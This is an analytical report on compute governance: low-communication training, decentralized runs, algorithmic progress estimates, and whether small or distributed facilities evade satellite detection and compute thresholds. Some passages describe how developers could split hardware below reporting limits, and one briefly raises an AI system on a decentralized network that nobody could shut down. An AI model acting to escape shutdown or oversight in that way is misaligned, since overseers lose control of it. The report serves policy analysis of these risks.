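Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for standard data parallelism. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over typical home connections, which upload 60 megabits per second.

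DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the traffic by letting the copies of the model diverge for a while. Each site trains its own copy for a number of inner steps, H, without contacting the others. The sites then compare their copies with the last shared version, θ, and calculate the average change:

Δ = average over all sites of (θ − the site's current parameters)

In an outer step, the developer treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every site starts the next round from the updated θ. Because the sites communicate only once every H inner steps, the average traffic falls by a factor of H. The original experiments used values of H up to 500 with only a small loss of performance. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the parameters in fragments at different times, which also reduces the peak traffic.

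Unlike standard data parallelism, DiLoCo doesn't give the same result as training at one site. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one node (a computer or cluster with its own copy of the model) to eight had the same effect as dividing training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a single site to train an equally good model. That is a long extrapolation, but *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also describes performance falling as nodes or inner steps increase, although DiLoCo can beat standard training with few nodes.

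Google's results with a small number of nodes are more encouraging. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which a slow or broken group of chips doesn't hold up the rest. With eight groups, it matched standard training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. However, benchmark scores can hide a modest loss of compute, and these models are much smaller than those at the frontier. The comparison became more favorable as the models grew, which suggests the loss may be smaller at frontier scale.

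The same team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) notes that existing internet connections between data centers can provide that bandwidth. In simulated training across eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for standard data parallelism. If the method works for frontier models, a company will be able to connect its data centers without the very high-bandwidth links in Epoch AI's design.

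### Can volunteers and small companies reach the frontier?

Google's test used data centers owned by one company. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this distributed training and uses "decentralised" for projects in which a community contributes the computers and ultimately no central organization coordinates them. The people behind such projects often want to keep AI open and prevent a few companies from controlling it.

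By December 2025, the largest decentralized pretraining runs that Epoch AI had found were INTELLECT-1, Pluralis Research's 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model, and Nous Research's Consilience. They used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 800 to 8,000 times less than Grok 4. Developers have since completed a larger, 72-billion-parameter model, Covenant-72B. Its training run compressed the data sent between computers 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the computers spent 94.5% of the time training rather than waiting for the network. During the run, its network was about 300 times slower than the largest data centers.

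Decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, mainly because the projects would need someone to supply the chips. It is less concerned about bandwidth, because most projects have not yet combined the known methods of reducing network traffic.

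Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate how much hardware such projects might gather. Folding@home, which ran protein research on volunteers' computers, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, a network could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4's, in 100 days. Bitcoin's network uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of roughly one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

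The Bitcoin comparison is the more generous one, because Bitcoin pays people for their computation and a decentralized AI project would need a similar source of income. Even then, a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be only six times as large as Grok 4's, and frontier runs growing fivefold a year would pass that size in a little over a year. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects could expand their networks 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

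### What happens to the footprint

Epoch AI's design shows how splitting a run changes each part of the footprint:

| | One campus | 23 linked sites |
|---|---|---|
| Total power capacity | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| Largest site | 10 GW | About 0.8 GW |
| Average site | 10 GW | About 0.44 GW |
| Duration of the run | 100 days | 100–105 days |
| Long-distance fiber | None needed | 4,800 km |

The number of chips also stays the same. The largest site shrinks by 92%, but the average site would still be large and conspicuous, drawing more power than xAI's Colossus did in early 2025.

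Splitting a run could save some computation if it isolates failures. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. Standard training spent 58% of its time on useful work if it could continue without the failed chips, while Decoupled DiLoCo, with the chips split into eight groups, reached 88%. Douillard's lower figure of 27% for standard training matches the version that can't continue without the failed chips. But this saving doesn't require several sites, because a developer can divide the chips into eight groups inside one building.

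Training a model across thousands of small contributors would probably enlarge its footprint. If 10,000 nodes needed six times the compute, they would use about six times the energy on equally efficient chips, and more on the older hardware that volunteers often own. Some of that hardware would exist anyway, so the project would increase electricity use more than the number of chips.

The table compares two ways to carry out the same run, but developers may link sites because they want a run that no single site could host. Microsoft is expanding Fairwater Wisconsin to over 2 GW of computing equipment while also connecting it to Atlanta. In that case, the largest site keeps growing and the total footprint grows faster. Multi-site training therefore removes one of the obstacles that could have stopped developers from using efficiency gains for larger runs.

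### Fewer landmarks, but the same owners?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that people overstate the risk of governments losing track of frontier training if companies no longer need one enormous campus. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run, however many sites they use. A government could follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. Providers could share this information to catch a customer who splits a run among several of them.

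Heim and Pilz also expect the sites to remain visible, because each would still be large and joining them would take major fiber construction. The point about fiber is weaker now that Google has trained its 12-billion-parameter model with bandwidth that existing connections can provide. If the same method works at the frontier, inspectors can't rely on finding new cables. The argument about ownership doesn't depend on cables, because a company still has to buy or rent billions of dollars' worth of chips.

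Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could evade rules on large clusters by spreading hardware over many sites, each below the reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues raise the same possibility and recommend that cloud providers verify their customers' identities. They also mention a more speculative danger, that nobody could shut down an AI system running on a fully decentralized network.

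The disagreement is partly about whom governments need to watch. Heim and Pilz consider companies that train frontier models and mostly operate in the open, while Rahman considers a well-funded developer that is hiding. As countermeasures, he proposes chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protection, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Most of these would also help a government follow the dozen large owners, and none depends on spotting a large building.

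## How small a facility can train a model of fixed capability?

A developer that only wants to match an old model can multiply the savings from better chips by the savings from better methods. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 required a site of roughly 20 MW. Developers have since trained models that beat it on standard tests with so little compute that a site of a few hundred kilowatts would be enough. Some published rates of progress imply far smaller facilities, but nobody has come close to demonstrating them.

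### GPT-4's level after four years

OpenAI has never confirmed how it trained GPT-4. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of leaked details, the run used about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on some 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32–36% utilization. These figures are at least consistent with each other, since 25,000 A100s, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, would do about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days at 34% utilization. EPRI puts the cluster's capacity at 22 MW, rounded here to 20 MW.

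Suppose algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by *a* each year, and energy efficiency improves by a factor of *h*. For a run of the same duration, *t* years later:

power needed = original power / (a × h)^t

With *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.4, the power needed falls 4.2-fold a year, or about 311-fold in four years. That cuts 20 MW to about 65 kW, less than one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks draws. If the run lasted a full year, it would need only about 17 kW. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so these figures describe August 2026.

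The hardware part of the estimate is slightly optimistic for a small buyer. Four years of improvement at 1.4-fold a year gives a 3.8-fold gain, but an H100 does only about 1.8 times as many operations per joule as an A100. The same run would take about 80 H100s and 140 kW.

The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more, and published estimates differ greatly. The usual figure of about 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates 16× to 60×.

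| Algorithmic progress per year | Training compute after four years | Power for the same duration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.2 MW |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 65 kW |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP | 4 kW |
| 16× | 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 80 W |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.4 W |

The last row implies that one H100 could train a model as good as GPT-4 in about 70 minutes. Nobody can do this, so at least one of the published rates can't hold at GPT-4's level for four years in a row.

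### How researchers estimate the rate

The 3× estimate starts from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error depends on its number of parameters and the amount of training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also assumes that both become more effective at a steady exponential rate, so that one parameter or word of text in 2023 has the effect of several in 2015. The paper estimates this rate by fitting the extended law to models from 2012 to 2023. The method assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false and could bias the result substantially in either direction. The estimate also covers only pretraining.

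Ho and colleagues needed a measure of ability that works for both old and new models, because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, which implies that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

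The estimate depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20×. Ho and colleagues therefore give a range of 1× to 50×.

The MIRI estimate does not use *k*. The researcher chose a score on an index of ten benchmarks, listed each model that reached the score with less training compute than any before it, and fitted a line through them. The researcher repeated this for different scores, and the resulting rates had a median of 16× and a weighted average of about 60×.

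Fitting a line to the training compute of models with similar scores is simple and measures the right thing for a fixed capability, but with only a few models the line can be very steep by accident. At a score of 45, the compute needed appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. The first model to reach that score was Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model in the same range that had used much less, and methods could not have improved that much in a week.

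The researcher's forecast was more cautious than the headline figure: a 20× reduction in training compute over the following year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. A critic who called the method unreliable made a similar prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The researcher expected that the model matching it with the least compute a year later would need about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the critic expected 3 × 10²³.

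### Why the rates differ

The estimates partly measure different things. The MIRI researcher measured how quickly developers catch up with a level of capability already reached by others. These developers can use published methods and train on text generated by earlier models. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models that had learned from larger ones, so that they could measure how much methods had improved. The speed of catching up is the relevant measure for how small a facility can be.

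The MIRI figures also include gains from teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Longer reasoning lowers the training compute needed for a given score but raises the compute needed for each answer, so part of the saving only moves compute from training to use. Newer models may also score better because developers trained them for the tests.

Even on MIRI's method, the 60× average is too high for GPT-4. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a separate rate for each score on its index. GPT-4 scores 21.5, and the compute needed to reach 20 fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, which is close to the 6× estimate. At 8.6×, the calculation gives about 1 kW after four years, although the data cover little more than two.

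Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a best guess of 10× a year for algorithmic progress, including gains made after pretraining, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Its author, who also worked on the 3× estimate, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Other guesses are lower, such as the rate of about 4× a year that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave in 2025, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

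### Do small developers get the same gains?

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing modern improvements from small language models one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the older LSTM design, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

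This is far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* found for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction, which showed developers how to divide compute better between model size and training text.

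In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. When the results are extrapolated to the typical large run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the two changes explain 88% of a 3,360-fold total gain, on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold. Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation is very long, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP.

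Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones. This doesn't mean that a small facility gets less help in matching GPT-4, because the gain depends on the size of the run that the new method replaces. If a method's advantage grows with scale, it saves the most compute on capabilities that used to need the largest runs, such as GPT-4's. Developers gain the least if they trained weak models on tiny budgets before and still do.

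Their results raise a different problem for the GPT-4 calculation. Transformers appeared in 2017 and the Chinchilla correction in early 2022, both before OpenAI finished training GPT-4. If these two changes account for most of the historical 3× a year, a developer starting from GPT-4 can't get those gains again. Gundlach and colleagues show that the starting point can be misleading, since the efficiency of a series of growing models can rise 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

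Any further fall in compute since GPT-4 must have another source, and the best candidate is training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better data explains most of the measured gains, though he thought new algorithms had recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining public training recipes and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57× a year.

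This helps small developers, because anyone can download the text. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, since large models have the capacity to learn from almost everything. They haven't tested this at larger scales.

The experiment's overall rate, 1.57× a year, is much lower than the others. At that rate, training a model at GPT-4's level would still need about 860 kW after four years. The experiment probably understates progress, because it leaves out text written by other models, training in reasoning, and everything else developers do after pretraining. But it is strong evidence against the 60× row in the table. A run of 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with 2025 methods would match a run of about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with 2019 methods, and GPT-3 used more than ten thousand times the larger figure in 2020.

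### Checking the calculation against real models

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. Training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster would have needed about 3.5 MW under Epoch AI's assumptions about overhead.

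Later models used much less training compute. The table compares three of them with GPT-4 as if each had been trained on H100s at 40% utilization for 95 days, so the differences in power come only from training compute. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Released | Training compute | GPQA Diamond | H100s needed | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
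| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 31% | 6,600 | 11 MW |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 59% | 1,000 | 1.7 MW |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 62% | 240 | 410 kW |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 62% | 100 | 165 kW |

Anyone can download the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as it used for GPT-3, or a seventieth of what it used for GPT-4. If gpt-oss-20b is at least as good as GPT-4, the compute needed to reach GPT-4's capability fell by a factor of at least 4 a year from the end of GPT-4's training, or nearly 6 a year from its release. At a factor of 3 a year, the original calculation would have given about 270 kW for August 2025, so actual progress has been somewhat faster.

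How much faster depends on whether these small models are really better than GPT-4. GPQA is a poor guide on its own, since guessing would score 25% and GPT-4 did only slightly better. Both small models also reason at length before answering. The gap is much narrower on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In figures that Epoch AI collected, GPT-4 has 1,275 points, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 1,328 and gpt-oss-20b has 1,330. GPT-4 reportedly has about 1.8 trillion parameters, and it can probably recall many obscure facts that a model with 20 or 30 billion can't.

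A few hundred kilowatts is therefore a reasonable estimate for training a model that matches GPT-4 on most tests, and developers have trained such models with the corresponding amount of compute. The 65 kW figure for 2026 is plausible. No model in the table comes close to the 4 kW figure, which would require training with only about a twentieth of the compute used for gpt-oss-20b.

### Running a model is much easier than training it

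The fact that a model runs on a home computer does not show that someone could train it there. Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, can run models that match the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. The data end in August 2025, and the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

Models of that size took slightly longer to reach GPT-4's level, between 13 and 18 months from its release depending on the measure. Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium passed GPT-4 on GPQA in April 2024, Google's Gemma 2 27B on LMArena in June, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on the ten-benchmark index in September.

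Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so writing a 1,000-token answer takes roughly 6 trillion FLOP, which a modern chip can do in a fraction of a second. Training the model took over a hundred billion times as much computation. One H100 at 40% utilization would have needed about 62 years.

Larger open models trail the frontier by even less. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the lag behind the best closed models at four months in May 2026, and its *Data Insights* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. Someone who can download a model with the ability they want doesn't need to train one, however small a facility training would require.

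### What the calculation leaves out

The power figures cover only the final training run. *Report on frontier model training* estimates that GPT-4 cost about $500 million in total, while renting the hardware for the final run would have cost about $60 million. If the final run uses less than a quarter of research and development compute, as at the three companies with published figures, a developer repeating all the research would need at least four times the compute. It would therefore need at least 260 kW instead of 65 kW, or at least four times as long. A 260 kW facility is still small, and a developer that copies published methods can skip many of the experiments.

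A distilled model depends on a larger model that took much more compute to train. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT with only 3% of the training compute, as Epoch AI notes, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its large R1 model to improve one of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter models. The resulting model scored 62% on GPQA, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version. The small model's training compute and power don't include those of the cluster that trained R1.

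A small developer doesn't have to pay for the larger model if its parameters are public, but still depends on someone else having trained that model at a large site and either released it or sold access to it. The calculation therefore gives the size of the facility needed to catch up. A developer working alone from 2022 methods would need a much larger one.

Data and skill are harder to express in megawatts. Public text is free, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Skill can matter as much as years of progress, as DeepSeek showed by matching Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the compute. A less experienced team in a small facility could easily need ten times as much compute.

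Algorithmic progress also depends on large sites, because researchers need compute to test ideas. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever innovations would never have happened if compute had stayed expensive. The largest sites can now run experiments at a scale that was recently the frontier. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-scale training runs every month. If developers stopped building such sites, the compute needed for a fixed capability would probably fall more slowly.

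## Do small facilities for older capabilities undermine compute governance?

Developers can now train a model at GPT-4's level in a facility of a few hundred kilowatts, far too small to recognize in a satellite image. GPT-4 has not proved catastrophically dangerous, but a later model might, and the power needed to match it would fall in the same way. Regulators who rely on finding large sites would lose track of that capability within a few years. How much this matters depends on whether an old capability stays dangerous and whether governments can trace the chips instead of looking for the buildings.

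### Who reaches a capability, and when?

Pilz and colleagues make the fullest case that governments would have time to prepare. They distinguish a model's performance, a measured score such as prediction error, from its capabilities, the real problems it can solve. Performance improves smoothly as training gets cheaper, but a capability can appear suddenly once performance passes some level. In their model, the largest investor reaches each capability first and has moved on to stronger ones by the time smaller developers catch up.

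The paper doesn't estimate how long catching up takes, but published rates of progress give a rough idea. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor f each year, a developer with 1/k of the leader's budget reaches it after:

delay in years = ln k / ln f

Pilz and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, or grown about 1.41-fold a year. Multiplying this by the rate of algorithmic progress gives f.

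| Follower's budget | Delay if algorithms improve 3× a year | Delay if algorithms improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of the leader's | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 1/100 | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1/10,000 | 6.4 years | 3.5 years |

If the leader spent $100 million, the bottom row describes someone with $10,000.

In its simplest form, the model assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and developers can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders' budgets have grown quickly, and a leader that quadruples its spending to reach a capability sooner adds about a year to everyone else's delay. Leading developers also publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, so others have to wait for leaks, departing staff or independent discovery.

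The assumption that developers can use only their own models matters more, and it makes the delay look longer than it is. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, everyone has that model's capabilities, and the company can't take them back. The best open models are already only months behind the best closed ones, and theft of closed models could shorten the delay further. How long governments have to prepare therefore depends at least as much on what leading developers release, and how well they guard the rest, as on how fast training gets cheaper.

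### What governments could do with the time

Dangerous capabilities would mostly appear first at a few large companies. Pilz and colleagues want governments to make those companies test their models and share what they find, so that others can prepare before the capabilities spread. A leading developer could use its stronger model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. It would also have far more chips to run defensive models on. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and control laboratory equipment, which would make dangerous biological knowledge harder to use.

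This only works if the developer notices the danger, and some capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely used. The leader also has to stay well ahead. If models approach a ceiling, where extra performance adds little real ability, smaller developers catch up and the defensive advantage shrinks. Some defenses would also be unwelcome even if they worked. For example, protecting people from AI manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages.

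Some capabilities may never have required a large site. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. They worry that specialized biological models of a similar size could be misused. Rules on large training runs would not cover such models, even without efficiency gains.

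### Is the danger relative or absolute?

Preparing defenses makes the most sense if danger is relative, meaning that a model is dangerous mainly when it is better than the models used to defend against it. If danger is instead absolute, a capability that allows mass harm is just as harmful three years later, when many more people have it.

The two views imply moving compute thresholds in opposite directions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for extra scrutiny, intended to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Barnett, who takes the absolute view, argues that thresholds have to fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train dangerous models. Even a fixed threshold becomes more burdensome as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end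 of 2028, 165 models will have exceeded the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act and 81 will have exceeded 10²⁶.

Relative danger seems to describe much of cybersecurity reasonably well, because once a strong model finds a flaw and engineers repair it, a weaker model can no longer exploit it. It fits biology badly because, as Pilz and colleagues note, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds that defenses can arrive too late even where they would eventually succeed. Engineers may one day secure all critical computer systems, but attackers could have capable models first.

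Pilz and colleagues concede much of this. They write that oversight and defense may both be inadequate if AI lets individuals cause very large harm, or if models at some level of performance are inherently uncontrollable. In either case, they would consider moratoria on some research. The two sides mainly disagree about how likely such capabilities are, and neither has measured that.

### Is training compute the right thing to regulate?

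Another objection is that training compute is a poor guide to risk at any time. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in 2024 that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Developers can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, training it on a larger model's output, or fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect substantial danger from the use and further training of existing models.

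*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute at the time of use could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. The gains have limits, though, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute per answer might not be able to make good use of most of it.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. Sastry and colleagues value it because governments can count it, and Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call thresholds one of many tools, to use alongside tests of what models can do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies to Hooker that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies able to evaluate AI risks well. It adds that a registration requirement has little downside, since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork.

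That is a good answer for registration but a weaker one for bans, where a misplaced threshold either stops useful work or permits a dangerous model. It also doesn't address the falling cost of older capabilities, since a model that drops below the threshold no longer has to be registered.

### What size escapes notice?

Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of computing equipment. It generally includes only sites whose equipment will draw roughly 100 MW or more when complete, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. The threshold is partly a choice about what to study, but Epoch AI also says smaller sites are harder to find.

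*How to Catch a GPU* suggests that determined observers could find sites about a tenth the size. The table's training compute figures assume H100s at 40% utilization with Epoch AI's usual overheads. The counts include data centers of every kind and are probably too low.

| Facility power | Possible training run in 100 days | Data centers at least this large, worldwide | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
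| 100 MW | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No estimate | Yes |
| 10 MW | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 335–1,325 | Probably |
| 1 MW | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Somewhere between the rows above and below | Not reliably |
| 0.1 MW | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 10,000–30,000 | No |

The 10 MW figure comes from a single experiment, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to do much better than open research. Still, the true limit would have to be below 1 MW for a GPT-4-level training site to be visible today.

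Newer capabilities would take some time to fit in a small facility. Grok 4 needed a site of around 170 MW in 2025. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold, a developer could match Grok 4 with less than 10 MW after about two years, and with less than 1 MW after about three and a half. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year instead, getting below 10 MW would take about one year.

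A facility too small for satellites to spot is still expensive. At Epoch AI's prices, a 10 MW site costs about $400 million, most of it for chips. The first developers able to train such a model unnoticed would therefore be wealthy companies or governments, and they would still have to obtain the chips.

### Following the chips

Small facilities make existing chips much harder to find, but do little to stop governments from tracking new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* treats these as separate tasks, and preventing misuse at sites already under inspection as a third. Inspectors who know where a chip is can keep checking it even if dangerous training runs come to need fewer chips. New chips are also relatively easy to track at present, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most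 advanced machines for printing their circuits.

If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips already sold, but that search would still be hard. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

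Both Barnett and Scher and colleagues point out that, for older capabilities, the number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. One in a thousand of those 3.4 million chips is about 3,400. If all were as fast as H100s, their owners could do about 30 training runs the size of gpt-oss-20b's at once. A register covering 99% of chips would be very useful for watching the frontier but much less useful for preventing an old capability from spreading.

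A register would barely affect ordinary users, because few people own data-center chips. Barnett's other proposals would affect small buyers more. He wants new chips to stop working unless they can securely prove their location, and he wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access instead. A small company could still rent the computation, but it would depend on a cloud provider and lose some privacy. He considers these drawbacks small compared with losing all ability to restrain AI.

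### Thresholds that fall

Several proposals would let regulators lower a compute limit as algorithms improve. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, would give this power to a new international agency. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, based on tests of models' capabilities.

It is unclear where such a limit should start. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposals that would ban training above a certain size. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

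The lowest is in the draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. They describe their numbers as best guesses:

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|
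| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

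The limits on clusters and training runs support each other. Sixteen H100s, the largest private cluster permitted, would take about 18 days at 40% utilization to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with such a cluster could break the ban only very slowly.

The draft would not prevent developers from reaching GPT-4's level again. A training run the size of gpt-oss-20b's would be allowed with approval, but one the size of DeepSeek-V3's would be banned. This is deliberate, since Scher and colleagues consider today's models safe enough to keep using and want to stop stronger ones.

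With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, however, the limits would soon be too high. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years to give the same protection. After that, governments would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable.

They therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well. Limits on hardware probably wouldn't stop that research, because *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Progress can also come in jumps, and a large one could leave little time to adjust a threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal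 to nearly two years of average progress.

The procedure for changing the limits might also fail when it mattered. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower a threshold at once, but only for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change.

### What MIRI's limits would cost ordinary users

People who only use AI could keep the models they have, but they would give up better general-purpose models, possibly for decades, and any medical or economic benefits those models might have brought. This is by far the largest drawback of the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge it.

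A limit of sixteen H100s would affect hobbyists little at first. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own them. But if the price of computation keeps halving every two years, the same capacity will cost about $60,000 after six years. By then the limit could affect many small businesses and some enthusiasts, even if nobody lowers it.

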